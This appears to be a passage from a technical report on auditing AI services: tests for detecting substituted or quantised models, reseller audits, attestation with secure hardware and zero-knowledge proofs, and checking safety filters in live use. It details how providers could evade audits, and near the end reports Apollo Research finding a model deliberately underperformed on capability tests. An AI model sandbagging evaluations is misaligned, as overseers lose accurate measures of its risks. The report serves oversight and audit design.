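Cai and colleagues tested existing detection methods against a provider trying to hide a substitution. In earlier work, classifiers trained to recognise each model's writing style were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. When they had to tell a model from its 8-bit version, their accuracy was 49–52%, no better than guessing.

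Asking the service which model it runs was also unreliable. Models' answers about their family and developer were usually correct, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or quantisation were. A hidden instruction could make them give another model's name. Benchmarks were little better, because quantised models scored almost the same as the originals, and a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame it for a low score.

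For smaller models, the MMD test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, even when every answer came from an 8-bit version. Its power was higher for larger models, but fell to about 5% when the 8-bit version supplied only a fifth of the answers. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, although both studies used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers. Their median included 4-bit models and watermarks, which may be easier to detect. Auditors should therefore measure the test's power on the model in question rather than rely on either study's figures.

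Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a determined provider. They recommend trusted execution environments, which can attest which model a chip is running. Their conclusion applies mainly to subtle or partial substitution, because a provider that answers every request with an unrelated model is still likely to be caught.

### The arithmetic of mixed service

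Suppose a share *q* of the answers comes from the genuine model and the rest from a substitute. For any measured feature of the answers, such as their average length or score:

service average = q × genuine average + (1 − q) × substitute average

Subtracting the genuine average leaves:

difference = (1 − q) × (substitute average − genuine average)

The difference therefore shrinks in proportion to (1 − *q*). Random noise in an average of *n* answers shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − *q*)². If half the answers are genuine, the difference halves and the auditor needs four times as many queries. (The MMD formula gives a squared distance, so its value falls to a quarter, but the number of queries still grows fourfold.)

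| Genuine share, *q* | Queries needed when only averages differ | Queries needed when single answers stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 1× |
| 50% | 4× | 2× |
| 80% | 25× | 5× |
| 90% | 100× | 10× |
| 95% | 400× | 20× |

An audit that needs 250 queries to detect a complete swap would need 25,000 if 90% of the answers still came from the evaluated model. The provider would also save much less money, since it would still run the expensive model to produce those answers.

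The last column applies when the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model almost never would. Suppose the substitute supplies 10% of the answers and 30% of those are recognisable. Each query has a 3% chance of exposing it, so 99 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one recognisable answer. Halving the substitute's share only doubles the number of queries needed, to 199. But if the genuine model gives such an answer once in 100 queries, an auditor who flags a service after one such answer will wrongly flag 63% of honest services over 99 queries.

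*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports both patterns using IRIS, a test in which the tester asks a service for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. For distinct commercial models, detecting a substitute took about 64 queries when it supplied 5% of the answers, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Halving the share only doubled the number of queries, as in the last column of the table.

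In a fixed audit of 80 queries, IRIS detected a 30% share with average power of 85% and a 1.7% false-alarm rate. These results exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, because their answers were too similar. IRIS needs a trusted service for comparison but doesn't need access to model weights, so it can work for closed models.

A provider may also send different kinds of request to different models, so *q* can vary. An audit made up of easy questions could miss a substitute that handles only long programming tasks. The auditor should use prompts that reflect real use and analyse each kind separately.

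### Checking individual answers against the weights

Newer methods look for evidence in each answer, which makes a small share of substitutes easier to find. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the reference model to measure how surprising each answer is. A token is more surprising the lower the probability that the reference model gives it. The test adds up the surprise over a whole answer and compares it with what the model would expect of its own text:

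z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Answers from an honest provider should usually have a *z* near zero and seldom above 3. But an honest provider may use a different temperature or discourage repetition, which can make all its answers look more or less surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the sum of the scores is closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if this count is higher than in nearly all simulated audits under each of 16–19 legitimate configurations.

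In simulated audits of 200 requests, the highest false-alarm rate among 26 honest services was 6.9%. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the audits detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, with a median of 99%. In the main comparisons, the MMD and rank-based tests had no power to detect substitution at that share once their thresholds allowed for the same range of honest configurations.

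API-TAIL almost entirely failed to detect an older version of Qwen substituted for the newer one when Qwen's own developer served it under ordinary user settings. The detection rate was zero at a 10% share and 7% at a 25% share. When another provider served the same older version, the test detected it 69% of the time at a 10% share. The test also treats 8-bit weights as legitimate, so an auditor who needs to rule out quantisation needs another method.

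Karvonen and colleagues get much more precise results by using the service's random numbers. Most modern serving software chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider uses an agreed seed (the starting value for the random numbers), the auditor can reproduce them and see which token the reference model would have chosen. The test, Token-DiFR, then calculates:

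margin = highest total − total for the token the service returned

The margin is zero when the two choices agree, as they did for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. A high average margin suggests different weights or settings. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit models from honestly served ones almost perfectly. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to reproduce, so the auditor doesn't need the provider's help to test any service that offers an open-weight model.

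Smaller deviations are harder to detect when honest services use different chips. For one Qwen model, raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from the normal variation between two types of Nvidia chip.

An auditor with legal access could also use Token-DiFR for the random re-checks of recorded answers described earlier. If each answer were long enough to classify with near certainty, checking 29 would give a 95% chance of finding a substitute model that produced 10% of the answers. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating one, since a model can typically process existing text three to five times faster than it writes new text.

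| Test | What the auditor needs | Size of audit | Detection power | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Text from both models | 250 queries | Median 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models; about 5% in a study of smaller 8-bit models | 5% by design; 8–14% after an honest chip change |
| Token probabilities | Weights, and probabilities from the API | Not fixed | Sensitive to quantisation, but no measured rate | Depend on chips and software |
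| Rank-based uniformity | Weights | 100 queries | Average 39–64% for 4-bit models; about 5% for two of three 8-bit models | 5% by design; 6–9% after an honest chip change |
| Random-number prompts | A trusted service | 80 queries | Average 85% for a 30% share, excluding similar pairs | 1.7% |
| Count of surprising answers | Weights | 200 queries | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings for a 10% share | Up to 6.9% |
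| Token check with a known seed | Weights, and a seed or temperature zero | 300 tokens | Almost perfect for 4-bit models | Depend on the variety of honest hardware |

### What audits of real services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11, even though they accepted any service that matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights. One set of prompts cost less than $1 per service. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers were also unusually uniform, which different sampling settings could explain. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

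Later audits of open-weight models also found widespread differences. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software. A sensitive test will therefore flag many services that run some version of the right model.

Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time for a harmless reason. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so few characters matched. Restoring the space reduced the flag rate to 21%.

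Resellers of closed models are a more serious concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 research papers to access models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the services. The researchers tested eight models at three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends selected questions to a model and matches its answers to a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of model and service, the answers matched a different model from the one the service claimed to provide.

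In controlled tests, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 4.7% and 18.7% for the MMD test. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 services would be expected to fail by chance. Two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model that the providers may have substituted to cut costs.

In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would have little financial reason to do this, so a fingerprinting or routing error may be more likely. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the 46% failure rate may not apply to the other 14.

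A correct match does not guarantee the same behavior either. All three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. On a set of harmful requests disguised by one jailbreak method, they scored about 0.67 for harmfulness and Google's service scored 0.90. A safety evaluation run through these resellers would have understated the official model's risk. An auditor should therefore check which service the evaluators used as well as which one the public uses.

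### From a flag to a finding

Suppose an auditor runs a test with 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate on 1,000 services, 50 of which use a substitute. The test will flag about 39 of those 50 and about 48 of the 950 services that don't use one, so more than half of the flags will be wrong.

If the auditor runs three independent audits of each service and flags it only when at least two are positive, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7% and power rises to 87%. The auditor would then flag about 43 dishonest services and seven honest ones, but the audits would cost three times as much. In their field audit, Gao and colleagues repeated each test ten times and failed a service only if at least half the results were positive.

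The auditor also has to correct for the number of tests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, there is a 27% chance of at least one false alarm among 31 honest services. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests, so keeping the overall chance below 1% requires a rate of about 0.03% per service. Gao and colleagues used this correction to combine results from three sets of prompts. The stricter rate makes substitutions harder to detect, so the auditor needs more queries.

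Neither measure removes a false alarm with a lasting cause, such as the missing space, because the alarm will recur every time the test is repeated. The auditor should first run the test on the genuine model with several kinds of chip, software and settings to learn how much results vary among honest services. A second test that measures something different can also help rule out formatting problems.

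After completing the repeats, the auditor should ask for the provider's records before making any accusation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers during their audit because doing so might have changed how the services behaved. For the dates and times of the test, the records to request are:

- the hash and numerical precision of the weights on each server
- the software version, sampling settings and any hidden instructions
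- the logs showing which model answered each request
- any reports of faults
- for a reseller, the invoices from its own supplier

The auditor can then run the reference model in the configuration that the provider describes and repeat the comparison. If the difference disappears, the provider's explanation is probably correct. If it remains, the auditor can report that the service's answers are inconsistent with the evaluated model and give the test's error rates. That wouldn't prove which model the service runs. It also wouldn't prove that anyone intended to deceive, because a reseller's supplier may have made the change without telling the reseller. Whatever the cause, a confirmed difference that could affect safety is a reason to repeat the relevant safety tests on the service itself.

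## Binding test results to a model with cryptography and secure hardware

A hash of the evaluated weights helps an auditor only if there is evidence that both the test and the later public service ran on those weights. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run the test independently, but developers guard their weights as trade secrets. Auditors also have reason to hide their test questions from developers, who might train on them.

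*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that neither side can see the other's files. A TEE is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, encrypts its memory, and can attest which program it ran.

### From a registered hash to a signed answer

Suppose a developer has registered the hash of its model's weights in a test plan. The audit then has seven steps:

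1. The cloud operator starts a TEE from a program whose source code is public. The program creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the program.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the chip maker's key, and the hash against the published program. They then know which program will receive their files.
3. The developer uses the new public key to encrypt the weights and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
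4. The program decrypts and hashes the files, then runs the test in a sandbox, a further isolated space that stops malicious code from interfering with the recorded hashes.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the weights, test code and questions to the score, and the program publishes it in a public log.
6. To offer the model to the public, the provider starts another TEE and loads the weights. The program there stops if their hash differs from the one in the log.
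7. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the weights and the score.

The auditor compares the hash in the test plan with the hashes in the log and in the service's answers. If the developer tested a weaker checkpoint or replaced the model after the test, the hashes will not all match. Users can check the statements too, and can show a regulator a signed answer that reveals a problem the test missed.

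Comparing hashes avoids the false alarms that different chips cause in tests of a model's outputs. But it treats a quantised copy as a different model, because the copy has a different hash. Schnabl and colleagues add an optional step in which a TEE quantises the model and signs a statement linking the two hashes. They suggest that a developer could then rely on the quantised model's score when serving the full model.

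An auditor should be wary of that suggestion. In their experiments, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, although part of the gap came from a different limit on text length. If a dangerous-capability test run on the 4-bit version showed a similar gap, the auditor would underestimate what the public can do with the full model.

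### What a signed score can hide

The program releases only one overall score. This keeps the questions and answers confidential, but it also prevents the auditor from reading the transcripts to find refusals and software errors. In the experiment, excluding answers that the marking program couldn't interpret raises the score from 51.4% to 57.4%, so about one answer in ten failed because of its format. An auditor should therefore write the test code to report refusals and unreadable answers separately.

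A developer could also repeat a test and publish whichever signed score suits it. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on three machine configurations and got 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, a spread they attribute to randomness in how the model chooses tokens. Their protocol publishes a signed statement each time the program starts, so an auditor can count the starts and ask about any that have no score.

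### Trusting the chip maker

The procedure depends on trusting the company that makes the secure hardware. If that company signed false statements or lost control of its signing key, any model could appear to have any score. In the prototype, this company is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from several makers and decide later whose statements to trust. This makes the score more reliable but puts the weights and questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any of the TEEs could expose them.

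Researchers have found such flaws in commercial TEEs. Some let an attacker infer secrets from patterns visible from outside, while others let an attacker disturb the protected program with badly timed interruptions or misleading information about memory. The machine's operator has the best opportunity to exploit these flaws, and may be the company under audit. The signed statement identifies the firmware and program versions, so an auditor can reject versions with known flaws. If someone discovers a flaw after the audit, the auditor should repeat the test on a corrected version.

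Someone also has to check the public program. Cai and colleagues describe a service in which the signed measurements cover the operating system, the disk and the software that runs the model. All of the software that runs the model must be open source, but the weights can stay private. The program checks that a given model name always refers to weights with the same hash.

### The cost of protected hardware

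Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors because Amazon's trusted execution environment (TEE) didn't support AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an Nvidia L40S chip without a TEE. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the L40S. A test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days on the prototype, compared with under an hour and a half on the L40S.

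Very little of the slowdown came from the TEE. The same number of processor cores without a TEE produced 2.04 tokens a second, only 11% more. The TEE roughly doubled the price because it required a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses AI chips with TEEs to cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

Cai and colleagues measured a smaller loss on one H100, which has a TEE of its own. They ran Llama 3 8B with and without protection:

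| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |

A busy provider would care most about the 3%, since it serves many users at once and charges by the token. A cost that small is a weak excuse for refusing attestation, though the provider still has to install suitable hardware, publish its serving software and give users a way to check the attestations.

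Both experiments used models that fit on one AI chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TEEs on AI chips could not yet span several chips. An auditor of a larger model should therefore ask for measurements on the hardware that will run it.

### Proving a score with mathematics

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the test on its own machines and produces a small file that anyone can check, usually within seconds. If the cryptography is sound, the developer has practically no chance of producing a file that passes unless the claimed score came from the committed weights.

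To make the proof, the developer turns the model's calculations into equations between whole numbers. For example, dividing *a* by *c* and rounding down to *b* becomes:

a = b × c + r, where 0 ≤ r < c

For example, 17 ÷ 5 is written as 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. The developer then proves that its secret numbers satisfy the equations. A language model does a huge number of calculations for each token, and the proof has to cover all of them, so proving takes far longer than running the model.

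*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a general tool for such proofs. The developer converts the model into equations, runs the test as usual, and produces a proof for each output. Every proof contains the hash of the weights, so an auditor can confirm that all the outputs came from the same model. The developer can publish the proofs together or combine them into one proof that reveals only the score. The method still reveals the model's general architecture.

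Their largest language-model experiment used nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte file of setup data. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. A 100-token answer would need more than three days of proving time, though several machines could share the work.

A provider can answer immediately and make these proofs later, as South and colleagues suggest, either for every answer or only when a user or auditor challenges one. But at nanoGPT's proving time, a random sample of 59 answers, each 100 tokens long, would take about 190 days of machine time to prove.

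*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to training. In its system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its training data, proves that training on this data produced the committed weights, and then answers an auditor's questions with further proofs. An auditor could ask whether the data contained certain copyrighted works, or whether a recommendation system was suppressing some posts. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit doesn't protect against data deliberately corrupted before the developer commits to it.

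Proofs of training are still far from practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT*, a paper from October 2026, notes that another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image model. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take more than three months. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that work on such proofs is only beginning to produce prototypes.

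### Faster proofs for larger models

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of this cost by proving how the finished model performs and ignoring how the developer trained it. The order of the steps prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure of performance and the range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
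3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer calculates the result and proves that it came from the committed weights.

The usual measure is the model's loss on the text, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that appear:

loss = −Σ log(probability of each token)

If the model assigns two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. For a safety test, the text could be a dangerous request followed by a refusal. A low loss on the refusal would mean the model is likely to refuse in those words.

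Proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the larger model's proof took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. That model is 52,000 times larger than nanoGPT, yet proving took about a twentieth of the time. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations, not from a complete proof, so they may understate the full time.

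| Study | Model | What the developer proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Image generator, 1.1 million parameters | One output | 142 seconds |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | Training on one image | 48–328 seconds, depending on precision |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | Main operations for scoring a text | 41–59 seconds |
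| Liang and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion parameters | Main operations for scoring a text | 131 seconds |

The comparison with nanoGPT also makes the newer method look better than it is, because the two tasks differ. A model can score an existing text in one pass, but it has to write an answer one token at a time. If scoring each text needs a separate 131-second proof, a test with 200 texts would take just over seven hours, which is reasonable for an audit. An evaluation in which the model writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes would need much more proving, and the auditor would also need evidence of what the tools did.

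Liang and colleagues also prove the result for a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. Before applying the result to the deployed model, an auditor should confirm that the copy came from the deployed weights and performs about as well.

### Hiding the questions among others

If the provider knows which questions belong to an audit, it can change its answers to those questions and leave the public service as it was. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) responds to several years of research on this problem, mostly in fairness audits. Earlier studies showed that a company could select data that made an unfair system look fair, give misleading explanations of its decisions, or alter only the answers an auditor sees. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report, which found that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese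 regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, then run the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements. Godinot had earlier shown, with different colleagues, that auditors can detect altered answers if they know something about the correct answers and the provider is unaware that they know it.

Their new method concerns systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. It measures fairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates, and a provider passes if the gap is within a set tolerance. In an ordinary audit, the number of answers an unfair provider must change to pass is at least:

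(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the sample

If 400 cases are split evenly between two groups and the gap between the groups is one percentage point too large, altering 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers is enough to remove the excess. An auditor is unlikely to notice two altered answers among 400.

In the new method, the provider and the auditor agree on a larger set of cases, and the provider commits to an answer for each. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a way of looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to make the whole set look fair. It also has to leave a margin, since a random sample may have a larger fairness gap than the full set.

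To catch altered answers, the auditor includes control questions to which it already knows the model's normal answers, for example from using the public service. The chance of detecting the alterations is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here *m* of the *n* answers are false, *k* is the number of control questions, and *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a control question.

Godinot and colleagues trained small classifiers on three public datasets and calculated what would happen if a provider tried to hide half of its gap. The agreed set was twice the size of the sample. These are some of the results with 50 control questions:

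| Dataset and groups | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden sample | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending predictions, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The provider has to alter four times as many answers in a set twice as large, so the share of false answers doubles. This improves detection by up to a factor of two, but it helps little when the smaller group is a small part of the data, as in the hate speech case. Enlarging the agreed set further would add false answers but might not raise their share, and detection with the control questions depends on that share.

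The real improvement may be smaller than these figures. They are based on a mathematical bound on how many changes are enough for the provider to pass reliably, but fewer might be enough. For the reoffending data, a standard sampling estimate is that about 94 changes would give the provider an 80% chance of passing. The chance of detection would then be about 75%, only slightly better than the 68% in an ordinary audit.

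Looking up one answer takes about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and less than four seconds in an eight-gigabyte database. Most of the work is in answering the extra cases, which is trivial for a small classifier but would be substantial for a language model writing long answers.

The method also doesn't tie the answers to any weights. A provider could answer the whole set with a model it doesn't offer to the public, and the auditor would have to rely on the control questions to detect this. Godinot and colleagues note that a committed model could process encrypted questions instead, but this is slow and often requires changes to the model. For language models, a TEE currently looks more practical because it both hides the questions and identifies the weights.

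| Method | What it establishes | What the auditor must trust | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | These weights and this test produced the signed score | The hardware maker and the public program | 8 billion parameters | 48 times the ordinary price in a prototype without AI chips; 3–15% lower speed on an H100 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this result on these inputs | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Small models for complete proofs; 13 billion parameters for the main operations | 46 minutes per token for nanoGPT; 131 seconds for the main operations at 13 billion |
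| Hidden sample | The provider fixed its answers without knowing which ones the auditor would read | The cryptography, the control questions and the choice of cases | Small classifiers | Answering the extra cases, plus milliseconds to seconds per lookup |

### Inadequate tests and unattested copies

Any of these methods can produce a valid proof for a useless test. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", so the auditor must still judge whether the test was hard enough and suited to the risk.

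The proofs also don't cover copies of a model that run without them. A provider could attest the service that the auditor examines while sending other customers to ordinary servers with different weights. The auditor can look for this by using normal customer accounts at random times and treating a missing signed statement as a failed check. The auditor can also compare the chips in signed statements with the provider's inventory and ask what the rest were running. Output tests are still useful for services without attestation.

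A matching hash also doesn't rule out changes outside the weights. Hidden instructions, sampling settings and filters can change how a service behaves, so the signed measurements should cover them too. If a filter runs on a separate server outside the TEE, the provider could switch it off without changing the hashes, so the auditor has to test the filter directly.

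## Checking that required safeguards work in use

After confirming that the right model is running, an auditor still has to check its safeguards. A safeguard may exist only in a document, or it may be installed but miss much of what it should stop. It may also work well on one product and be absent from another. A safeguard requirement achieves its purpose only if the safeguard works on all the traffic it should cover.

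### Documented, installed and working

| State of the safeguard | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Safety framework, published safety report, internal policy | Nobody has built it |
| Installed | Configuration files, software versions, logs showing that it runs | It misses harmful requests, or some traffic never reaches it |
| Working | Tests of the live service across products and customers | The tests were too easy, or someone has changed the safeguard since |

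OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for a programming model released in February 2026, the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, and a slower model then checks whether the prompt or answer is too dangerous to allow.

OpenAI reports a "system reliability" above 99.9% for the filter, which presumably means it was running almost all the time. On deliberately difficult examples labelled by experts, the filter's second stage caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers, though it probably does better on ordinary traffic. An auditor who confirmed only that the filter was running would not learn what it missed.

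The first stage can also miss dangerous answers, since OpenAI set it to recognise at least 90% of cybersecurity content. If the two stages' mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 0.9 × 88.8%, or 80%, of the difficult dangerous answers. The true figure may be higher, because the most dangerous content may be the easiest to recognise as cybersecurity content.

### How a weaker safeguard replaces the required one

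A provider may install a weaker filter than the one that was assessed. Most filters give each request a score and block those above a limit, so raising the limit weakens the filter without changing its name or version. Providers have a commercial reason to do this, because false alarms can inconvenience paying customers. In OpenAI's test, only 24.1% of the answers that the second stage flagged were dangerous.

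A filter can also change for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's outside testers worked with earlier Codex models, and OpenAI updated both the filter's configuration and the policy behind it during or after the tests. OpenAI disclosed this and expected the newer model to make little difference. An auditor should still ask for a short retest of the final model and filter together.

A safeguard may cover only some products or customers. The share of dangerous requests it stops is then:

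share stopped = share of dangerous requests that reach the filter × share of those it catches

If a filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests it receives, but receives only 60% of all dangerous requests, it stops 57% of them. Some safeguards deliberately differ between products. OpenAI gives verified security professionals more access, and its enforcement thresholds vary by product. Companies that build on its models can attach an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one user instead of the whole company. The auditor should ask how many companies attach these identifiers.

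A human reviewer may have no real power to intervene. Yew and colleagues cite earlier legal work on companies adding a "token" human to an AI system to avoid liability, and a similar argument that a doctor's review can take software outside American rules on medical devices. The auditor can start by checking the reviewer's workload. Someone who approves 1,200 decisions in an eight-hour day has 24 seconds for each. A reviewer who rarely overrules the system may be seeing good decisions, so the auditor should add some known bad ones and count how many the reviewer stops. The auditor should also check that a rejection takes effect without a manager's approval.

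A company can also present a certificate in place of the control it describes. Delve is a start-up selling software that helps companies obtain security certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower alleged that it fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The allegations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls, and certificates for ISO 27001, an international information security standard. Writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, the whistleblower also alleged that the company hosted public pages listing security measures that its customers had never implemented.

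Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The start-up investor Y Combinator has since parted ways with Delve. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

According to Development Corporate, part of the alleged evidence is that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors. Shared wording alone is weak evidence because auditors use templates, but identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain. An auditor who receives a certificate should therefore pick a few of the controls it lists and ask to see them operating. These certificates cover general security, so at most they support a claim that a developer protects its model weights, and they are not evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests.

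### What Volkswagen's cars did on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later explained that the cars' software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software let the emissions controls work fully during a test, but switched to settings that made them less effective on the road.

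In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit of about 0.04 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW X5 generally stayed at or below the limit, so the roads or the equipment were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

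Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator then tested updated cars and found they still polluted too much. After regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a defeat device. The EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit and that about 482,000 were on American roads. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

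An AI auditor can copy much of this method. The researchers measured the product in normal use, compared it with a similar product, and published a result that regulators could check. The regulators tested again after the promised repair. The road measurements showed that the cars polluted too much but not why, and the manufacturer explained only after regulators threatened to withhold approval. Test requests can likewise show that a filter fails, but the auditor needs the provider's records to find out whether someone weakened it.

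The comparison fails in several ways. Cars of the same model ran much the same software, and Volkswagen needed a recall to change it, so testers could learn a lot about hundreds of thousands of cars by measuring two. An AI provider can change a filter in minutes and use different settings for different customers. Testing one account may therefore reveal little about other accounts, or about the same account a week later. Volkswagen also didn't know who was driving its cars, whereas an AI provider sees every request and the account that sent it.

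The results are also harder to judge than nitrogen oxide emissions, which have a unit and a legal limit. Experts may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, as OpenAI acknowledges in its card. A gap between tests and use also isn't always planned. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, reported that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on capability questions, even when given no reason to.

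### Test requests from ordinary accounts

To measure a safeguard in use, the auditor opens accounts as an ordinary customer would and sends requests that the safeguard should stop. The auditor also needs to send harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Experts then judge the answers without knowing which product produced them. A regulator or a contract should authorise the test in advance, but the provider should not know which accounts the auditor will use.

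An account's history can affect the test result. OpenAI counts violations against each account and may restrict or ban it. The tenth request from an account might therefore fail because of the previous nine, even if the filter would have allowed it from a new customer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company's monitors send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2, so an auditor may be testing the wrong model. It is better to use many accounts, send a few requests from each, and record which model answered if the service reveals it.

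Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 random requests and the safeguard stops them all. If it failed with probability *p* on each request, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

With no failures in 3,000 requests, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%. This limit comes from the sampling formula used earlier for servers, solved for the failure rate. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so showing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 requests without a failure. One failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to about 0.21%.

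Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million requests of this kind a year could let up to about 1,000 through. The 0.1% limit also assumes the experts recognise every failure. If they miss a fifth of them, the limit rises to about 0.125%.

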